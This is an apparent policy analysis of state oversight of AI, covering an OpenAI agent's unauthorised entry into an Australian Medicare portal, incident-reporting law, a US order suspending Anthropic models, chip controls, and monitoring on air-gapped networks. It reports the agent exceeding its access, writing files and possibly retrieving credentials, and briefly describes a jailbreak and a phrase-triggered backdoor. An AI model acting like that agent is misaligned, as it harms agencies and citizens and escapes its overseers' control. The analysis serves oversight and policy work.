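Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare intrusion at the time. In July, after a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching its earlier training and test runs for other organisations its models had affected. The search covered billions of runs, and by 12 August the security team had documented the intrusion.

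At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s reporting, the five-paragraph message described the flaw and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, and OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

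The two sides agree on most of what happened. The agent entered parts of the system that OpenAI had not authorised it to enter, neither side has found evidence that it reached anyone's medical records, and OpenAI accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. They also agree that the agent wrote files, although this at first seemed to be in dispute. On the day of the announcement, Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account did not support Albanese's claim that the agent had written files. However, OpenAI had mentioned the test file in an email to Services Australia two weeks earlier, and its apology says that the model wrote files.

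It is less clear whether the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that it had, but the statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more as its review went on. The difference mattered to Services Australia because an agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them.

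Albanese called the incident a hack, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported in November that it was unclear whether the breach had violated any Australian law.

OpenAI's review found activity at three other public bodies, most of it less serious. At the health institute, the agents failed to get past the access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model used credentials from a public mapping tool to obtain configuration data and operating logs. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to query a health agency's reporting system, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information was meant to be public. By October the company had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's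 AI Inquiry* (2026). Anthropic told the same parliamentary inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

### How the delay divides

OpenAI notified Australia by email just under 83 days after the intrusion. Most reports say 84 days because they count from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

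For the first 54 days, up to 12 August, OpenAI held records of the intrusion but had not noticed it. It then knew about the intrusion for another 29 days without telling the Australian government. The company says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account. That excuse is weaker because the flaw remained open to anyone else who discovered it. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the incident.

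The government was also slow, though less so. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and opened the email after about 36 hours, on a Friday afternoon. Its staff began testing the reported flaw the following Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the company offered them.

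GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that an earlier audit by the national auditor had judged Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The government's own inquiry, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found that officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but none designed to recognise something this unfamiliar, so nobody considered the wider implications early on. It also judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

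OpenAI is thus responsible for most of the time between the intrusion and the government's response. But Services Australia also had almost 83 days to notice that an outsider was running commands on its server, and it learned of this from OpenAI.

### What the case means for local monitoring

Advocates of local monitoring argue that a state must know promptly what AI systems do to its services and data. They say that suppliers see more than the state does and choose what to pass on and when, so a state that depends on them will find out late or not at all. They assume that the state could see enough for itself with the right tools, and conclude that it should hold those tools at home.

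Nobody in the Medicare case disputed the need for prompt knowledge. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and OpenAI conceded the point. PM&C's claim that developers have the greatest visibility of their models' behaviour and emerging risks also holds up well, and the 29 days of silence show how long a company can wait when it sets its own timetable. In another lapse, OpenAI publicly discussed what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters reported on it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as saying that its disclosure practices had to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

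The weak point is the assumption that Australia could have seen enough for itself. A gateway for the government's own AI systems would have recorded nothing, because no Australian official had sent the agent a request. Monitoring the portal might have caught the intrusion, since it is odd for a statistics server to suddenly list its own program files, and security teams have watched for such behaviour for decades. This is also local monitoring, and the case is a good reason to fund more of it.

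Even a perfect server log, showing strange commands arriving from an internet address, could not have shown that an AI model had sent them, that the model was looking for spending on skin medicines, or that OpenAI's models had also been probing other Australian bodies. Those facts were in OpenAI's records, and a search of those records revealed the intrusion.

OpenAI could make that search because the runs were its own and it had kept them. If a customer had been running the agent on terms that deleted everything after 30 days, the record of 18 June would have been gone by 18 July, almost four weeks before the security team documented the case. With zero retention, or with a downloaded model run on private machines without logs, there would have been no stored exchange to search. Retention may therefore protect a ministry that is the victim of such an incident, even though it worries the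 ministry as a customer.

The Medicare case therefore supports two measures that the argument for local monitoring tends to conflate. A state should monitor its own servers closely whatever AI it buys, and it needs a legal right to be told by suppliers about things it cannot see. The case offers little evidence about the value of a gateway for systems that a government does deploy. The argument for local monitoring is stronger for those systems, because every request comes from the deployer's own staff or software and the deployer can require a record of each one.

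### Duties to report incidents

Australia is moving towards such a right but has not yet created one. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering cyber incidents caused by agents and models that act against their developers' intentions. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), this sets neither a rule nor a start date. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government will also look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence.

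Albanese's plans go further than the wording of that recommendation. He announced an AI safety regulator that would enforce standards on every company wanting to offer frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) in Australia. Companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents and maintain security controls throughout development and deployment. The government plans to impose fines but has not said how large they would be. Information Age expects legislation in 2027.

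Some changes do not require a law. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that departments must urgently review the security of outdated computer systems. OpenAI says it has tightened the network restrictions on its research models and expanded its monitoring. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company's changes would include immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. The review also recommends exchanging staff with frontier developers and encouraging them to do research and training in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. This may be as useful as a reporting rule for a country that hosts none of the leading developers, because officials who know whom to call depend less on a public inbox.

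One of the two groups of reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required them to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, a developer should report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these developers since August 2026. Insurance Business reports that companies that obstruct or mislead the Commission's investigators can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

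The other group concerns *high-risk* systems, which include many that help officials decide on welfare benefits, asylum claims or policing. Article 73 gives the company that provides such a system at most 15 days to report a serious incident to national authorities, and less for a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these uses.

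If the Medicare intrusion had hit a European portal, the five-day limit would have required a report by about 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The limit would apply only if the incident counted as serious, which is doubtful when an agent reads program files and statistics but no personal records. The Act also excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before release. A lawyer could argue that a model operating on the live internet no longer fits that exclusion, but this is unsettled. Australia's proposed standards would cover such a case more clearly because they would apply to every stage of development.

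Neither approach would necessarily have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the intrusion. The European deadlines start only when a company learns that its model was involved, which is less likely to happen if the company seldom searches its records. To shorten the time before discovery, a law would have to require developers to monitor their own agents as they run and let someone outside the company check that they do.

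## Intervention: who can withdraw, change or stop a model

A ministry may see that its AI system is making mistakes and still be unable to correct them, because another organisation holds the weights. It may also lose a system that works well, because the supplier or the supplier's government withdraws it. The damage depends largely on how much warning the ministry gets and whether it has another system it can use.

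### What a supplier can do on its own

Suppliers retire old models to free computing power for new ones, and they normally announce the date well ahead. The British trade department's assistant was running on Claude 3 Sonnet in February 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic told developers it would retire the model in July. A deployer cannot prevent a retirement, but six months is usually long enough to test a replacement and rewrite the instructions that suited the old model.

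A suspension can be much quicker, because suppliers' terms commonly let them cut off a customer at once if they suspect misuse. The customer then has to contest the decision while the service is down.

A supplier can enforce its own conditions even on a state's intelligence service, as Microsoft did in Israel in 2025 without an order from any court or government. That August the *Guardian*, with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud on a vast scale. The Israeli military replied that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and said it had found evidence for parts of the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some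 storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry, because it does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians. An Israeli official said the loss did no operational damage. That is plausible, since the announcement came seven weeks after the August article and the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data within days of publication.

A supplier can also change a running service without notice, though a deployer may detect the change by running test questions every day. Many suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model. This keeps the weights the same, but the filters that decide which requests the model refuses may still change. Refusals can do harm in an emergency. Five U.S. senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that a company whose network OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026 had to investigate with a Chinese model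 because American models refused too much of the work. A deployer with such needs can ask in advance for an exemption from some filters, or keep a second model that it has tested on the same tasks.

### The deployer's own switch

A deployer can stop its own system without anyone's permission if it controls the connection to the model. This is simple with a chatbot, because the deployer can stop the gateway from forwarding questions and show a phone number on the website instead.

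An agent is harder to stop cleanly. If it runs on the supplier's machines, it may carry on with a task after the deployer has stopped sending new ones, so the deployer also has to cancel the passwords and access keys that let it into government systems. Officials then have to find out what the agent had already done. If it was stopped midway through 3,000 benefit payments, they can tell which claimants were paid only if the payment system keeps its own record.

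### Sanctions and the prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's investigations of Israel. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Many European politicians took this as proof that Washington could cut off an international institution's digital services.

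Microsoft disputes that reading. It acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection", but said that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court as a whole. In both versions, an official lost a working tool after an American order, but it remains unclear whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so to protect everyone else's. The court was evidently not reassured enough by Microsoft's statement. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package developed for Germany's public sector.

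Sanctions of this kind name a person or organization, so most customers can judge whether they are likely targets. In June 2026 an American order cut off every foreign user of a product.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had filters meant to block help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only selected organisations could use it, to find and repair software flaws. At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules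 impact global access to frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that fast, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night that the company's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were still available worldwide. A foreign ministry that had built something on Fable 5 in its first three days got no warning, but it could switch to an older model from the same supplier.

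Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to Reuters' account of the letter, carried by iTnews in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's filters. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, had used one to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's.

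Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models would do without a jailbreak. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify blocking a model, no developer could release one.

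In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that all eight other models the company tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders supported it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, called the government's response "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The public evidence favors Anthropic's position on this jailbreak. But officials may have known more than they wrote down, and the wider worry was reasonable because, by Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits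 software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Some observers suspected a different motive, since the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

### Whether an answer can be an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

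The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreign person.

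A more basic difficulty is that using a model remotely may not count as an export. When an official in Paris sends a prompt to a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only an answer comes back. The department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which it still publishes, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

The department could reply that access gives something away, because a rival can ask a model millions of questions and train another on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. The regulations do not count showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct the source code from the program. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and considers the legal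 framework plausible on its face. Some answers, such as working attack code, might be controlled technology. But that would justify blocking only those answers, unless Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute.

Members of Congress from both parties questioned the department about its procedure. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four of them asked whether it had followed the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies a new technology for control. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the department's letter and that none needed to.

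No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. Congress may settle the matter instead. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the House has passed a version of the act whose wording seems broad enough to cover access to AI models, while the Senate's version covers only rented computing infrastructure and users tied to a few countries such as China and Russia. IAPS, a policy institute, favours a version between the two. The legal doubt did not help foreign deployers, who lost access to the models whether or not the order was lawful.

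### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who reached it through AWS, Google or Microsoft had to wait until those services reconnected it. When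 the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for partners outside the United States.

Fable 5 returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. The filter succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming. Users are notified when a request is blocked, and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Foreign customers had no part in the negotiations over the model's return. They lost access for 18 days and then received a more restrictive version.

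HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has also changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify foreign users next time, an order against them would not have to affect Americans. That would remove one source of pressure on Washington to end a cut-off quickly.

### How other governments reacted

Two days after the order, Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission also took the episode as a further sign that Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty. At a G7 summit on 17 June, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, discussed with leaders and technology executives how "trusted partners" abroad might get access to the most advanced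 American models (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*).

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) says the kill switch is no longer hypothetical and calls for European computing power and frontier research. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, took the opposite view from Macron and said Europe was better off without models that posed such security risks. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) quotes Salla but argues that defenders need these models to find flaws before attackers do.

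### Control through the chips

An order like the one in June cannot reach a ministry that runs a downloaded model in its own building, but the ministry still needs chips. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, and the US government controls who may buy them. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the Commerce Department announced a rule on 16 November 2026 requiring new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Refusing a licence can stop a country from adding or replacing machines, but does not stop the ones it already has.

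Some American lawmakers want control to continue after the sale. Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported, to make exporters verify where their chips are. One estimate puts the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at more than 450,000. A leading proposal is to have the chip answer a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer takes t milliseconds to return, the chip's distance d from the server in kilometres satisfies

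d ≤ 300t / 2 = 150t.

A chip that answers after 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the computer that contacted it. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key so that another device cannot reply in its place.

Researchers at CSET compared five kinds of check and judged only the signal method and physical inspection good enough. In an interview by Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise says that inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than the signal method in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. He adds that the signal method has serious limitations.

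Being able to locate a chip does not mean being able to disable it. Before the Chip Security Act was introduced, one of its sponsors, Bill Foster, planned rules that would also keep unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is narrower and requires a mechanism to verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes passages from that version that allow the Commerce Department to accept periodic inspections instead of signals.

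In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain its H20 chips, citing American experts who said that tracking and remote shut-off were mature technologies. The summons did not establish that the chips had these functions. Nvidia denied that its chips contain kill switches, back doors or spyware, and called proposals to build in such controls a "gift to hackers", according to 3dtested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

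By November 2026 Congress was considering including the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December. The chip industry's association had called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Foster said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Buyers therefore still worry that a foreign government's chips could be shut off remotely, although there is no public case of this happening. The power to refuse new chips is already in use.

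### From the risk of withdrawal to domestic control

The case for domestic control that many Europeans drew from June can be set out in four premises:

1. A foreign supplier or its government can withdraw a model that a state uses.
2. It may do so against that state's wishes and with too little warning to arrange a replacement.
3. The loss would do serious harm.
4. A model under domestic control would prevent that loss.

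If all four hold for a particular service, the state has a strong reason to run that service on a model it controls.

The June 2026 cut-off showed that models can be withdrawn, and 90 minutes was too little warning. The harm from a withdrawal is less certain. AI Frontiers argued a week into the cut-off that Europe was not significantly worse off, because other models could do most of the same work and public administrations had not yet built American models deeply into their operations. That was a fair judgement about three-day-old models, but it will become less accurate as governments build more on newer ones. The harm also varies by service. An official can summarise a briefing by hand, but an agency that has replaced half its caseworkers with an agent cannot rehire them within days.

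Domestic control prevents an order like the one in June from working if the state already has the weights and the machines, but it does not guarantee access to newer generations of either. The state can keep the service running for years with its own copy, but the model will fall behind, and outages at home remain possible.

One reply is that cut-offs are rare. Suppose a ministry puts the chance of a serious one at 5 per cent a year, and expects it to cost €20 million without a fallback and €4 million with one. The fallback is then worth up to

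0.05 × (20 − 4) = €0.8 million a year.

These figures are invented, but they show why the rarity of cut-offs favours a modest precaution over doing nothing or building a national model. The 5 per cent is the weakest figure, because governments have too few cases to estimate it from. A cut-off is also most likely during a quarrel with Washington, when a ministry may need its systems most. The policy is changing too. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June, and Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go further.

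A second supplier helps only against events that do not affect both suppliers. In June that was enough, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models stayed available. A ministry that uses two American developers is protected from a dispute about one of them, but not from an order covering all American models. Two models rented through the same cloud company are both subject to its outages and account terms. A government worried about Washington needs at least one option outside American jurisdiction, such as a European supplier or an open-weight model on its own machines, and has to accept any resulting loss of capability.

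Microsoft said in April 2025 that it would contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. Suing could help, because a court can suspend an order while it considers the case. Until the court does so, the company has to obey, and wilful breaches of American export controls carry up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic disabled its models the same evening and negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer thinks that may have been quicker, which suggests that even a determined supplier may prefer a deal on terms its foreign customers never see. The stored code would be more useful than a lawsuit if the partners have practised running it.

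### What a tested fallback plan contains

Ministries can prepare for retirements, suspensions and orders with one plan, because in each case they lose access to the model. The plan starts with an inventory of where the model is used. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice from the week of the cut-off, tells organisations to look for both direct and indirect connections. Indirect ones include a sales or programming tool that calls the model in the background, or software that moves automatically to the newest version. The ministry then decides how long each service can do without AI, which might be an hour for a fraud check and a month for a drafting aid.

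Services that cannot wait for a replacement need a substitute model that is ready to run. The ministry has to approve the substitute beforehand for the same data, since a model in another company's cloud may fall under different secrecy rules. It also has to reserve capacity, because other customers will be switching at the same time. Anthropic was already rationing paying users' usage at peak hours in March 2026.

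The instructions, the test questions and the documents that the system searches have to be stored outside the supplier's cloud. Even then, a move can take longer than expected. If the British trade department left AWS, for instance, it would also have to replace the small Amazon model behind its assistant's search. Another company's model would turn the same passages into different numbers, so the department would have to reprocess every document before the search worked.

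The plan also names an official who can order the switch outside working hours, and describes how staff will do the work by hand if the substitute also fails. Contracts can require suppliers to give notice of model retirements and filter changes, but a supplier cannot give notice of an order it has not yet received.

The ministry can't rely on any of this until it has tried it. In a useful drill, the team disconnects the main model on an ordinary working day, without telling most of the staff, and measures how long the switch takes. It then runs its usual test questions on the substitute and compares the errors with the agreed limit. It also records when the main model went off and which one took over, as Greenberg Traurig advises, so that an auditor can later tell which model wrote which letter. After switching back to the main model, the team has to run the tests again, because the model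 may have changed while it was unavailable, as Fable 5 did.

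## Models inside closed government networks

An *air-gapped network* has no connection to the internet or to the supplier. Armed forces and intelligence agencies already keep their classified networks separate from the public internet. A ministry that runs its model on an air-gapped network is safe from an order like the one that cut off Fable 5's foreign users in June 2026. Once the model is running there, the developer normally receives no telemetry, cannot read the prompts and cannot send updates. The state decides who uses the model, for what and for how long, but it also takes over much of the developer's work.

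The best public evidence of how models operate inside closed government networks comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Officials said the company might disable its Claude models during a military operation, and the company said it had no means of doing so. Two courts have since ruled on the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest description of the arrangements. Its author, Judge Rita Lin, relied largely on declarations by Anthropic's executives, which the government had a strong incentive to contest but did not.

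### The work that passes to the state

A model on a closed government network has to be monitored by someone inside that network. Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for American national security agencies, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a prompt or change a reply, so a high score has no effect unless someone with access to the network reads it and acts. If Anthropic discovers a new kind of attack on its commercial customers, it can warn the Pentagon but cannot search the Pentagon's records for it.

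The ordinary software around a model, such as the operating system and the search index, needs security fixes. These take longer to install on a closed network because staff have to check each one and carry it in. Staff also have more time than they would on the open internet, because an attacker has to get inside the network before using a flaw.

The weights are harder to repair. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, because it cannot update a Claude model the way companies update conventional software. Until the replacement arrives, staff can only work around a fault by changing the instructions that go with each prompt, adding a filter, or taking the model off the task.

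In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A similar problem could be harder to fix on a classified network, where secrecy rules might stop users from showing the developer the refused prompts.

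A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot replace it from outside a closed network, so staff have less need for daily test questions to detect unannounced changes by the supplier. However, the model has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies the documents.

### How a new version gets in

The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. That clearance covers the company, and each new model needs a separate approval.

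Anthropic delivers a new model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that run the machines then test the model's security and evaluate its answers to prompts that imitate real work, comparing them with answers from other models and from people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback and requests. The new model replaces the old one only if the Pentagon approves it for operational use.

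On a strictly air-gapped network, someone also has to carry the files across, usually on a storage device. Comparing a fingerprint of the files before and after the transfer shows whether anyone altered them on the way.

Testing of this kind finds common faults much better than rare ones. If a model misbehaves at random on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n test prompts all come back clean is

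(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 test prompts is about 5 per cent. Testers who find none can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails less often than that. But a department that sends 100,000 prompts a day could still have nearly 100 failures among them.

The formula does not help with deliberately hidden faults. A developer could in principle train a model to give wrong coordinates whenever a certain phrase appears, and prompts without the phrase would never reveal it.

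### The contract dispute

In June 2024, Anthropic became the first developer to put a frontier model on the American government's classified networks, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model.

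In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, objected to giving a private company a veto over military decisions.

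Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Michael objected to this as an "approval role" in operations, while Lin's order treats it as an offer to be flexible about the policy. Both descriptions are partly true. An officer who respected the contract might lose valuable minutes on the call, but Anthropic could not have stopped an officer from going ahead without calling.

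On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both dangerous and indispensable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February.

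The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Both allowed the Pentagon up to six months to change supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that this delay was inconsistent with a real emergency. The argument is persuasive, because a military that feared a remote shut-off would be taking a serious risk by relying on the model for another six months. But the Pentagon may have had no replacement ready.

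### The supply chain risk designation

American law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if it finds a risk of sabotage or similar interference. Hegseth made two such designations on 3 March. One used section 3252 of the military procurement code, which defines the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging a national security system, secretly adding unwanted functions to it, or otherwise subverting it. The other used section 4713 of the general procurement code, which includes attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system. Congress passed the law containing section 4713 in 2018 with the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in mind. Anthropic's lawyers knew of no earlier designation under that section.

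Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum the day before. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt that its limits had been crossed. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected to the company's statements in the press. The memorandum did not explain how Anthropic could technically reach a model on a military network. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

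On 9 March, Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. The same day, it challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### The shut-off claim in court

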